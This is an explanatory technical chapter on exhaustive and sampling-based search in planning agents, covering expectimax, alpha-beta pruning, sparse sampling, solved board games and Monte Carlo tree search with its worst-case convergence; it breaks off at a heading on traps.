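# Exhaustive Search and Learned Tree Search in Planning Agents

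## Planning over predicted trajectories

A planning agent is a program that, before each move, predicts the results of various sequences of actions, scores the predictions and acts on the best one. Chess and Go programs work this way, as do many robot controllers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world in their heads and try out actions on these models first.

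An agent that examines every possible sequence of actions is certain to find the best one according to its predictions. But the number of sequences multiplies with each further step, so no computer can examine them all except in tiny problems. Working systems therefore sample, and many use neural networks to choose which possibilities to examine. This saves a great deal of computation, but the agent may choose differently from an exhaustive planner. That difference matters when the argument for an agent's safety depends on how it plans.

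### The parts of a planning agent

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes roughly as follows. At any moment the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r = R(s, a), which is a single number. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A chess position satisfies this assumption if it includes castling rights and similar information. A single camera image usually does not, because it shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention two common solutions, adding past information to the state or giving the network a memory.

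A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …). Its return *G* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the episode ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans as if it had about 20 steps left.

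The world model *M* is the function that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Sometimes the designer can supply it, as in Go, where the rules are a perfect world model. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules and must learn its model from data. The Physical Intelligence Team uses "world model" more broadly, to mean a compressed model of how the physical world changes that covers every kind of sensor, but planning needs only the narrower function. The horizon *h* is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

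A policy π(a | s) gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. Value functions estimate future reward without simulating future steps. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect from *s* if it first takes action *a*. Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards, so a value function is always defined for a particular policy, whether the agent's current one or the best possible one.

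### One planning cycle

An agent in state s₀ runs candidate action sequences through the world model, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. The resulting trajectories share their beginnings, so they form a tree with s₀ at the root and the last predicted states at the leaves. A node's branching factor is its number of successors.

Next the agent scores each trajectory. Rewards up to the horizon come from the model, and a value function can stand in for everything beyond:

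score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₕ)

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula of this kind for TD-MPC2, a leading agent for simulated control tasks, and note that planners with learned models often look only three steps ahead. With such a short horizon, the last term of the formula accounts for most of the future. Parr, in *Tree Search*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, calls the choice between searching and relying on a value function a false dichotomy, since many practical programs search to some depth and use value estimates at the leaves.

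The agent then picks the best-scoring candidate, carries out only its first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Replanning lets the agent recover when its prediction is wrong. But as Parr points out, the agent must stop to search before every action, which may be too slow for controlling a machine, and it repeats much of the same work each time.

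When outcomes are random, a fixed sequence of actions can be worse than a plan whose later actions depend on what the agent observes. Murphy gives an example with two decisions, each up or down. Going down first yields 20 for certain. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one the next move must be up to earn 30, in the other it must be down, and the wrong move earns nothing. A planner that compares fixed sequences calculates that "up, up" and "up, down" are each worth 15 on average, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for observing the state before the second move calculates that going up guarantees 30. Replanning after the first move doesn't help the first planner, because it has already gone down. Exhaustive planning of the second kind, which takes the maximum over actions and the average over chance outcomes, is called expectimax.

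### Searching to act and searching to train

In the cycle just described, the agent searches in order to choose an action, which is called decision-time planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own world model, as an example. Decision-time planning is slow, but its main advantage, according to Murphy, is flexibility. One can train a world model on data without rewards and then use it to plan for any reward.

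An agent can also use search to learn. It searches from many states, records the result of each search, and trains a policy network to produce the same results without searching, a process called distillation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, does this with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree selectively through repeated sampled passes and counts how often each available move is tried. AlphaZero uses these counts to choose its moves, and also converts them into probabilities that the policy network is trained to match.

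Planning over predicted trajectories differs from background planning, in which the agent generates imagined trajectories with its current policy and improves the policy on them by ordinary reinforcement learning. Dreamer, a family of agents that has learned to play Minecraft, works this way, without needing to search over alternatives. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared background planning with planning at decision time. Background planning performed better in the classical forms of the two methods, while decision-time planning did as well or better in their modern forms, both when the agent learned as it planned and when it had to transfer to new tasks.

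A bad search at decision time spoils only one move, because the next search starts afresh, but a bad search during training changes the policy's weights and can affect later moves that the agent makes without searching. The policy also only approximates the searches it learned from, so an argument about what the search would choose does not automatically apply to the policy.

### A two-route example

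A toy problem helps distinguish the possible faults. An agent must choose between two routes. Route A returns 0.6 whatever the agent does afterwards. Route B leads to two successive choices between left and right, giving four possible continuations. Going left and then right returns 1, and the other three continuations return 0. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and this basic version is deterministic.

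The hazard variant changes only the good continuation of Route B, which still returns 1 but now has a 1% chance of a further loss of 1,000.

Route B's value depends on what the agent does later, so a planner that evaluates it by a typical continuation will reach a very different estimate from one that follows each continuation to its end. The hazard is also rare and large, which makes it hard for any sampling-based method to handle.

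### Search error and model error

If the agent takes Route A in the basic version, it has done worse than it could, and there are two possible explanations. The world model may predict every outcome correctly, but the planner never tried left-then-right. This is a search error, and an exact planner (one that returns the action exhaustive search would return on the same model and reward) would have taken Route B. Or the world model may wrongly predict a return of 0 for left-then-right. This is a model error, a gap between what the model predicts and what happens, and exhaustive search would also take Route A.

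The two can be put into one sum. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the agent can really expect if it takes *a* and then acts as well as possible, and let Q̂(s, a) be the same quantity worked out inside the world model. Call the really best action *b*, the exact planner's action *x*, and the action actually chosen *c*. The search error is Q̂(s, x) − Q̂(s, c). What the agent loses by this one decision is

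Q(s, b) − Q(s, c) = [Q(s, b) − Q̂(s, b)] + [Q̂(s, b) − Q̂(s, c)] + [Q̂(s, c) − Q(s, c)].

The outer brackets contain only model error. The middle one is at most the search error, because *x* is by definition the action with the highest Q̂. So if the model's values are never off by more than ε, the loss is at most the search error plus 2ε. A perfect search reduces the search error to zero but does not change the 2ε. A planner with a small search error has high fidelity, but it will still act badly if its model is poor.

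If a planner stops at its horizon and chooses badly because the value estimate at a leaf is wrong, the mistake counts as search error, since an exhaustive search with the same model and reward would not have relied on that estimate.

Search error can be severe even when the model is perfect. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward, every other action leads to a dead end, and the only reward is at the far end. Their planner tries *m* random sequences of *h* actions. With *A* actions available at each step, it finds the one useful sequence with probability 1 − (1 − 1/Aʰ)ᵐ. For ten actions and 1,000 sequences, this is about 0.63 when *h* is 3 and about one in ten million when *h* is 10. The planner even has a perfect value function at the leaves, but this does not help because nearly every leaf it reaches is the dead end. Taking the action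 with the highest value at each step would have solved the problem. Uniform random search is a weak baseline, but practical planners use a learned policy to propose better candidates.

Outside such constructed cases, researchers rarely have an exact planner to compare with, so they have to diagnose the fault indirectly. One way is to check how the system's own model scores a solution known to be correct. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applies this test to neural networks that solve problems in symbolic mathematics. When the network was allowed a single answer, it scored the correct solution below its own top candidate in 91.6% of failures, so a perfect search would have failed in those cases too. With ten answers allowed, the figure was 65.2%.

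Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, applied the test to planning agents that work from camera images. These agents sample action sequences, keep the best few and sample again near them, over several rounds. They score each sequence by the distance between its predicted outcome and a picture of the goal. On 64 development tasks in PushT, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into position, one planner failed 20 times. In 17 of those failures, a known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen a good plan over any of them if its search had found one. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. The scoring rule itself worked well on real outcomes, separating successes from failures with an accuracy measure of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is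 guessing. The measure was only 0.54 when the rule was applied to the model's predictions of those outcomes.

The remedy depended on the type of failure. Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only where the search had been at fault, and the improvement was clear for only one of the world models. On Metaworld, leaving the model out worked better. Averaging the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model was used to choose among the demonstrations. The failure labels used by Jia and colleagues are a little looser than "search error" and "model error". A "scoring failure" could come from a bad scoring rule as well as from a bad model, and the search may also have missed a good plan in the same case.

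The two errors also interact. More search reduces search error but gives the planner more chances to choose a candidate that the model overestimates, because the best-looking of *N* candidates tends to be one of these. Jia and colleagues calculate that, if the candidates are about equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with spread σ, the chosen candidate looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). That is roughly 4.3σ for the 9,000 candidates their PushT planner evaluates for each plan. The calculation assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas the planner adapts its candidates as it goes, so Jia and colleagues treat the result as a prediction to test.

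### What a safety property is

A safety property is a claim about what an agent will not do, or has no incentive to do, under listed assumptions. For example, the claim might be that a warehouse robot never drives into an aisle where a person is standing, provided that its sensors detect every person and its brakes work. The assumptions are part of the claim, so if dust covers a sensor and the robot hits someone, the accident does not refute the property, but the property did not protect that person either.

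The assumptions made about a planning agent may include exact planning, meaning that the agent always returns the best-scoring plan. Suppose someone proves that the best-scoring plan never contains a certain action and concludes that the agent will never take it. This conclusion holds if the agent plans exactly. An agent with search error sometimes returns a different plan, which the proof does not cover.

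In the hazard variant of the two-route problem, the agent properly accounts for the possible loss only if its 1% probability is reflected in the final score. The Physical Intelligence Team warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training dataset. A world model learned from such data may therefore omit the hazard, and an exact planner using that model will fail to account for it. Better data would help in that case, but a sampling planner can miss the loss even with a perfect model if none of its samples includes it.

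## Exhaustive search and what it guarantees

An exhaustive planner cannot miss the hazard by chance, because it follows every outcome the world model allows and weights each one by its probability. The drawback is the amount of computation this takes, which some methods reduce without changing the answer.

### Expectimax and minimax

Let Vₕ(s) be the best expected return over the next *h* steps from state *s*. With no steps left there is nothing more to earn, so V₀(s) = 0. For longer horizons,

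Vₕ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The planner works out the best return from each next state, averages these returns, adds the immediate reward, and takes the action with the highest total.

In a two-player game the other player's choice replaces chance. The agent takes the maximum over moves on its own turns and assumes that the opponent takes the minimum:

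V(s) = maxₐ V(s′) when the agent moves, and V(s) = minₐ V(s′) when the opponent moves,

where s′ is the position after move *a*. Finished games get fixed values, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is minimax. If the opponent plays worse than assumed, the agent gets at least the calculated value.

In the basic two-route example, expectimax starts from the last choice. If the agent takes Route B and goes left, its last choice returns 0 for left and 1 for right, so that state is worth 1. If it takes Route B and goes right, both last choices return 0. Route B is therefore worth 1, and the planner prefers it to Route A, which is worth 0.6.

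In the hazard variant, the good continuation returns 1 in 99% of cases and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in the rest, so its expected return is 0.99 − 9.99 = −9. If the planner took Route B, it would now choose one of the continuations that return 0. Route B is therefore worth 0, and the planner chooses Route A.

Expectimax is not especially cautious, however. If the loss has probability *p*, the good continuation is worth 1 − 1,000*p*, which exceeds 0.6 when *p* is below 0.0004. An exact planner will therefore risk a loss of 1,000 for an extra 0.4 if the loss happens less than once in 2,500 times. A planner that treated chance as an opponent would value the continuation at −999 and refuse it at any probability above zero.

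### The cost of looking at everything

At each step the tree branches for every action, then for every outcome of that action. With *k* actions and *n* outcomes for each, the branching factor is b = kn. There are *b* nodes after one step, b² after two and bʰ at the horizon, *h* steps from the root. The whole tree has (bʰ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes, most of them in the last layer. The table below gives the number of leaves, using Parr's figures of about 37 moves per turn in chess and 200 in Go.

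| Branching factor | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two actions, no chance) | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 12 (four actions, three outcomes each) | 144 | 20,736 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| 37 (chess) | 1,369 | 1.9 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10³¹ |
| 200 (Go) | 40,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ |

At a billion leaves per second, a computer would take 56 days to search ten steps of chess (five moves by each player) and over three million years to search ten steps of Go. Even a computer a thousand times faster would search less than two steps further in chess in the same time. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) wanted to approximate AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by expectimax. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, they called the computation needed for the full calculation "unacceptable for all but tiny values"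 of the horizon.

### What the guarantee covers

For a given model, reward and horizon, expectimax chooses an action with the highest expected return. The calculation includes every trajectory the model allows, however unlikely. If several actions tie, the guarantee does not determine which one the agent will take.

The guarantee does not cover errors in the model, so an exact planner whose model omits the hazard takes Route B every time. The same happens if the model is right but the designer left the loss out of the reward. An exact planner maximizes the reward as written, so it is also certain to find any trajectory within the horizon that scores well for reasons the designer did not intend.

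Events beyond the horizon are the third gap, and here discounting gives a bound. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, the rewards after step *h* add up to at most

γʰR_max + γʰ⁺¹R_max + … = γʰR_max / (1 − γ).

Cutting the search off at *h* changes the calculated value of any action by at most this quantity, δ, so the chosen action is at most 2δ worse than the best one. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) solve for the horizon needed to keep δ below a chosen ε, which is log_γ(ε(1 − γ)/R_max).

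With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the planner must look 44 steps ahead for γ = 0.9, 104 steps for γ = 0.95 and 688 steps for γ = 0.99. Even with only two actions and no randomness, a 104-step search tree has 2 × 10³¹ leaves. R_max must also cover large losses, so a possible loss of 1,000 raises the horizon for γ = 0.99 from 688 to 1,375 steps. Without discounting, there is no such bound, and the search must run to the end of the episode.

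### Savings that keep the answer exact

Different action sequences often lead to the same state. A robot that goes north and then east reaches the same place as one that goes east and then north, and the best way to continue is the same for both. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state once for each number of remaining steps and then reuses it. Kearns and colleagues point out that if only N₀ states are reachable, no layer of the tree needs more than N₀ nodes, so the tree's size grows in proportion to N₀h rather than exponentially in the horizon *h*. On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves and a horizon of 20, there are about 10¹² action sequences but at most 2,000 combinations of state and remaining steps.

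This only helps when states are few enough to store and recur during the search. The state must also include everything that affects its value. In checkers, repeating a position can produce a draw, so the same arrangement of pieces can have different values depending on the moves that led to it. A program that merges such positions carelessly may wrongly record some as draws. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) had to develop an improved algorithm to deal with this in *Checkers Is Solved*.

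Alpha-beta pruning saves work in two-player games by ignoring moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the agent has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move. The agent can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they cannot make that move any better. To apply this throughout the tree, the algorithm keeps two numbers. Alpha is the score the agent can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold the agent. The algorithm ignores any line of play whose score falls outside this range.

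Alpha-beta saves the most work when it looks at the best move first in every position. It must still consider all of the agent's moves, but a single good reply is enough to reject each bad one, so the tree branches fully only at every other level. Schaeffer and colleagues give the number of positions as roughly b^(d/2) instead of b^d for a search of *d* moves. In chess, with d = 4, this reduces 1.9 million positions to a few thousand. It also means the program can search twice as deep in the same time. If the worst moves come first, alpha-beta may save nothing.

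A rough guess about which move is best is therefore very useful, and a wrong guess only slows the search. A neural network could order the moves, and the search would still return the minimax value. Chance makes pruning harder. In the hazard variant, a planner that has evaluated the 99% outcome cannot skip the remaining 1% without a bound on how bad that outcome could be, since a large enough loss would reverse the decision.

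In branch and bound, the planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each option and discards an option when its upper bound is below another option's lower bound. In the basic two-route example, a planner given an upper limit of 1 on any route's return could stop as soon as it found left-then-right. Parr recommends the method but warns against expecting large savings unless the bounds are highly informative.

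A* is a special case of branch and bound for finding the lowest-cost path to a goal. For each partial path ending at a node *n*, it adds the cost so far, g(n), to an estimate of the remaining cost, e(n), and always extends the path with the lowest total. The estimate, or heuristic, is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Straight-line distance is admissible for road travel because no road can be shorter.

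A* is guaranteed to return a lowest-cost path if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. When A* selects a path that has reached the goal at cost *c*, every other unfinished path has an estimated total cost of at least *c*. Because the estimates are never too high, none of those paths can reach the goal for less than *c*. If an estimate is too high, A* may pass over the best path and return a worse one. A network trained to predict remaining cost will usually overestimate in some places, so using it as the heuristic in A* gives up the guarantee, but using it to order moves in alpha-beta does not.

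### Sparse sampling

These savings don't address simulators with an enormous number of possible next states, as when a robot's position after each step varies continuously. The average in the expectimax formula then has too many terms to calculate even one step ahead. The sparse sampling algorithm of Kearns and colleagues averages over *C* randomly sampled next states instead of all of them. It needs only a generative model, meaning a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state.

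From the current state, the algorithm tries each of the *k* actions *C* times. It does the same from each of the resulting kC states, and continues to depth *H*. It gives the leaves a value of zero and works backwards, averaging over the *C* samples of each action and taking the maximum over actions:

V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ (1/C) Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum now runs over the *C* sampled next states. The running time is of order (kC)ᴴ. The number of states in the problem does not appear in this expression, so it may even be infinite.

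*C* need not grow with the number of possible next states, because the planner needs only the average of their values. A small sample can estimate that average well even if it represents the distribution of next states poorly. If all values lie within ±V_max, the probability that an average of *C* samples is off by more than λ is at most exp(−λ²C/V_max²). Errors from deeper levels shrink on the way up. If the estimates at one level are off by at most α, those at the level above are off by at most γ(λ + α), so the total stays below λ/(1 − γ) + γᴴV_max. Kearns and colleagues prove that for suitable *C* and *H* the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible from every state.

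The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the formulas give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples of each action at every node. The number of leaves would have more than 870 digits. These are worst-case values, and Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce them. One is to take fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, which reduces the running time to its square root. Another is to use an estimated value function at the leaves instead of zero.

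But no improvement of this kind can remove the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth *H* that has a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing above the leaves indicates where the reward is, so any algorithm that has only a simulator needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls to find it. To do better, a planner has to rely on some regularity in the problem.

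In the hazard variant, the probability that *C* samples of the good continuation all miss the loss is 0.99ᶜ, which is 90% for ten samples, 37% for a hundred and 0.7% for five hundred. When they all miss it, the planner values the continuation at 1 and takes Route B. The theorem covers this case because the *C* it requires grows with the square of V_max. Raising the largest possible loss from 1 to 1,000 while keeping ε fixed therefore multiplies the number of samples by at least a million. If an engineer instead picks *C* to suit the available computing time, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

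### How far exact solution has reached

Board games are a good test of exact planning because their rules give the planner a perfect model and their final results are clear. A game is weakly solved if researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. It is strongly solved if they know the value of every position that can arise.

Small games can be strongly solved with modest equipment. In *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025), minimax with alpha-beta pruning and no depth limit worked out the result of all 15,765,750 possible deals in 92 minutes on 20 processor cores. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a reduced version of the single-player number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, so the planner has to average over chance. Computing time still rises steeply with the size of the game. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four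 on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025), going from five rows to eight on a six-column board raises the number of positions from 2.8 billion to 32 trillion and the computing time from four minutes to nearly 18 hours.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had weakly solved it, and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their project began in 1989 and at its peak used over 200 processors at once. They used retrograde analysis, working backwards from the end of the game, to find the value of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. The resulting database held 39 trillion positions compressed into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the opening until each necessary line reached the database, which took roughly 10¹⁴ steps of computation.

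Schaeffer and colleagues needed both a database and forward search to solve checkers. They estimated that a database of the whole game would fill about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and that alpha-beta search alone would need to examine about 10²¹ positions even under unrealistically favourable assumptions. They used heuristic scores to decide what to search first, but counted only proven results towards the solution.

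Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it too is a draw. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 relevant positions with 50 empty squares and had a strong Othello program evaluate each for ten seconds, then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. Proving all the predictions meant solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. At the search speed Takizawa gives, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core around 1,300 years.

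Much of this effort went into positions where one side already seemed clearly winning. A strong player would not spend time on them, but they had to be searched for the proof because the program's evaluation might be wrong. Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults could have caused errors but considers it extremely unlikely that any error would change the result. Most of the computation ran on machines with error-correcting memory.

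A program that follows a weak solution can miss wins that an exact planner would take. Takizawa's Othello software never loses, but if the opponent blunders, it may only draw from a position it could win. The checkers proof has the same limitation. Building an exact planner for Othello remains an open task.

Chess endgame tables give the exact value of every position they contain. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that there are about 424 trillion legal positions with seven pieces, stored in 18.4 terabytes. Generating the tables took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of memory. In one position, the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves (moves by either player) to force a winning capture, far more than any exhaustive forward search could cover.

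With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables that takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of these positions. The set contains positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path, and such positions make up about half of the eight-piece endgames in actual play.

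The same account shows how much extra computation rare cases require when the answer must be exact. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but occasionally a knight, rook or bishop is the only correct choice. To calculate one type of endgame exactly, the program must first generate 175 other eight-piece endgames. If it considers only promotions to a queen, it needs just 8, but it gets the value of some positions wrong.

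Lichess does not expect complete eight-piece tables soon. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the seven-piece tables, has since written one that could in principle produce the eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. But he doubts that anyone will finish the set before the end of 2030, as he wrote under the name syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and Takizawa thinks even a weak solution might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

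## Monte Carlo tree search without learning

No exact planner exists for chess or full-sized Go, and a program has limited time to choose a move. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only a small part of the tree, one sampled trajectory at a time, and can give an answer whenever it has to stop. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. The same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which became the most widely used version. By 2008, the program MoGo had used UCT to reach master level in Go on a small 9 × 9 board.

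Like sparse sampling, MCTS needs only a simulator, but it spends more effort on actions that have done well so far instead of dividing its effort equally among all actions.

### The four steps

A simulation is one pass of MCTS from the root to a leaf and back. It has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the planner moves down the part of the tree it has already stored, choosing an action at each node, until it comes to an action it has not yet tried there.
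2. Expansion. It takes that action and adds the resulting state to the tree as a new node.
3. Rollout. From the new node it plays on with a simple policy, often a uniformly random one, until the episode ends or it reaches the horizon.
4. Backup. It goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every node and includes the return in every node's average.

UCT's contribution is the selection rule. In state *s* it picks the action with the highest value of

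Q̄(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where Q̄(s, a) is the average return of the simulations that took *a* in *s*, N(s) is the number of visits to *s*, and N(s, a) is the number of times the planner took *a* there. Untried actions come first. When it is the opponent's turn, the planner picks the action with the lowest average minus the second term. The constant *c* is typically √2 if returns lie between 0 and 1, according to Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*.

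When time runs out, the planner takes the root action with the highest average value or, in many programs, the one with the most visits. It can keep the part of the tree below that action for its next decision.

If there are very many actions, trying each one once may use up the available time. Pozanco and colleagues describe progressive widening, which addresses this by adding a new action at a node only when the node's visit count, raised to a power between 0 and 1, reaches the number of actions already added. With a power of one half, a node with 100 visits has considered about ten actions. The search gathers no information about the others, however good or dangerous they are.

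### Why the search explores

The choice at each node resembles that of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine with the best record may permanently abandon the best machine after one unlucky try. The second term of the formula prevents this by favoring actions with few visits, whose averages are still unreliable. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, as sampling error does. The logarithm keeps growing while the planner does not try an action, so every action eventually gets another try.

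Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tested different values of *c* in Mancala, a board game in which players capture stones. At c = 0 the search followed a few lines very deep and missed too many moves. At c = 20 it spread out almost as evenly as minimax. Against a minimax opponent of depth 8, it did best at c = 2.5. This value is not comparable with √2 because the planner scored positions by captured stones in these tests. In separate tests with random rollouts, they found that, for a fixed number of rollouts, running one per leaf and building a larger tree worked best.

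### The two routes again

Suppose a planner with c = √2 faces the basic two-route problem. Its first simulation takes Route A and returns 0.6. The second takes Route B and finishes with two random choices, which return 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so B's average return under random rollouts is 0.25. Suppose this rollout returns 0. Route A now scores 0.6 + 1.18 = 1.78 and Route B scores 1.18, so the planner takes A in the next two simulations. A's score is then down to 1.56 and B's is up to 1.67, so the fifth simulation takes Route B.

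More random rollouts from the start of Route B would only give a more precise estimate of the value of random play there, which is 0.25. Growing the tree corrects B's value, because as the planner returns to B, it stores the states along the way and applies the selection rule to the later choices too. Going left first sometimes leads to a reward and going right first never does, so the planner begins to favour left, and after left it begins to favour right. B's average passes 0.6 once more than three-fifths of all simulations through B have ended in left-then-right, and it continues to rise towards 1. A planner that has to stop before B's average passes 0.6 takes Route A, which is a search error.

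The hazard variant is harder. There is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance that all fifty passes through the good continuation miss the 1% loss, in which case the planner chooses Route B, as it would with sparse sampling. If exactly one of the fifty passes incurs the loss, the average is (49 − 999)/50 = −19, compared with a true value of −9. The estimate is never close to the true value at this sample size, but −19 is low enough to make the planner avoid the continuation.

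The scale of the rewards also matters. The exploration term is designed for returns between 0 and 1, so *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) divides each average by the widest possible spread of returns. In the hazard variant the spread is 1,000, which reduces the difference between returns of 0.6 and 0 to 0.0006. The exploration term would outweigh this difference for many millions of simulations, so the planner would try both routes about equally often. It would almost certainly encounter the loss, but the search would be very slow. Scaling by the returns usually seen would make the search much faster, but the exploration term would not account for the loss.

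### Convergence and the worst case

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT converges to the right answer. As Veness and colleagues restate the result for a finite horizon and a suitable *c*, the estimate at any node comes arbitrarily close to the expectimax value with probability approaching 1 as visits increase. The probability of picking a suboptimal action goes to zero. In two-player games, the estimates converge to the minimax values. The rollout policy makes no difference in the limit, because the stored tree eventually covers everything within the horizon, but it matters a great deal when time is short.

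Unlike a slot machine's payouts, which follow a fixed distribution, the returns at a node depend on the choices made below it, and these change as the search learns. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014) points out that the formula may therefore fail to give a true upper bound on an action's value. UCT's losses grow only logarithmically after an initial period, but that period can be extremely long.

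In one example, an agent moves along a chain of *D* steps and can continue or leave at each one. With *D* = 10, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, leaving at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last step, but continuing all ten times gives 1. The path to the best outcome therefore looks worse with each step, because the reward for leaving keeps falling.

Let m_d be the number of simulations that have passed through the node *d* steps along the chain when the search first finds the reward of 1. Leaving one step earlier has an average at least 1/D higher than continuing to this node, so the search continues only if the exploration term makes up the difference. With c = √2, this requires

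√( 2 ln m_(d−1) / m_d ) ≥ 1/D, and therefore m_(d−1) ≥ exp( m_d / 2D² ).

The number of visits at each node is thus at least an exponential function of the number at the next node, so the number at the root is at least a tower of exponentials. The original proof had a gap for rewards between 0 and 1, because the visit counts near the end of the chain are too small for the inequality to make them grow. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, closed the gap by showing that the counts at least double at each node until they are large enough. The corrected tower has about D − 3 log₂ D − 3 exponentials instead of D − 1, or about 77 instead of 99 for a chain of 100 steps.

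Replacing the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a square root increases exploration, but reduces the tower of exponentials only to a double exponential. For a 32-step chain, Orseau and Munos's formula gives at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations, although a complete binary tree of that depth has only 2³² leaves, about four billion. They prove a similar double exponential for the selection rule in AlphaGo, assuming that its learned prior gives both actions equal probability. In this deterministic example, a program could avoid the problem by never revisiting a branch it has finished searching, so they also consider an infinite tree in which no branch can be finished.

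Making the search safe against such cases can slow it down on easier trees. Coquelin and Munos propose an exploration term that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. It gives true upper bounds with high probability, and the total loss then grows only exponentially with depth. But if one half of a tree contained only zeros and the other only ones, this planner would still sample both almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, while ordinary UCT would quickly settle on the better half. Another of their algorithms avoids some of this work when leaves on the same branch have similar values, but the designer must know how similar they are.

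Shah, Xie and Xu later analysed convergence after a finite number of simulations. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes the result as a "corrected" UCT with better convergence properties. No correction can make the search fast on every problem, because any planner needs exponentially many simulator calls on Kearns and colleagues' hidden-reward tree.

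### Traps

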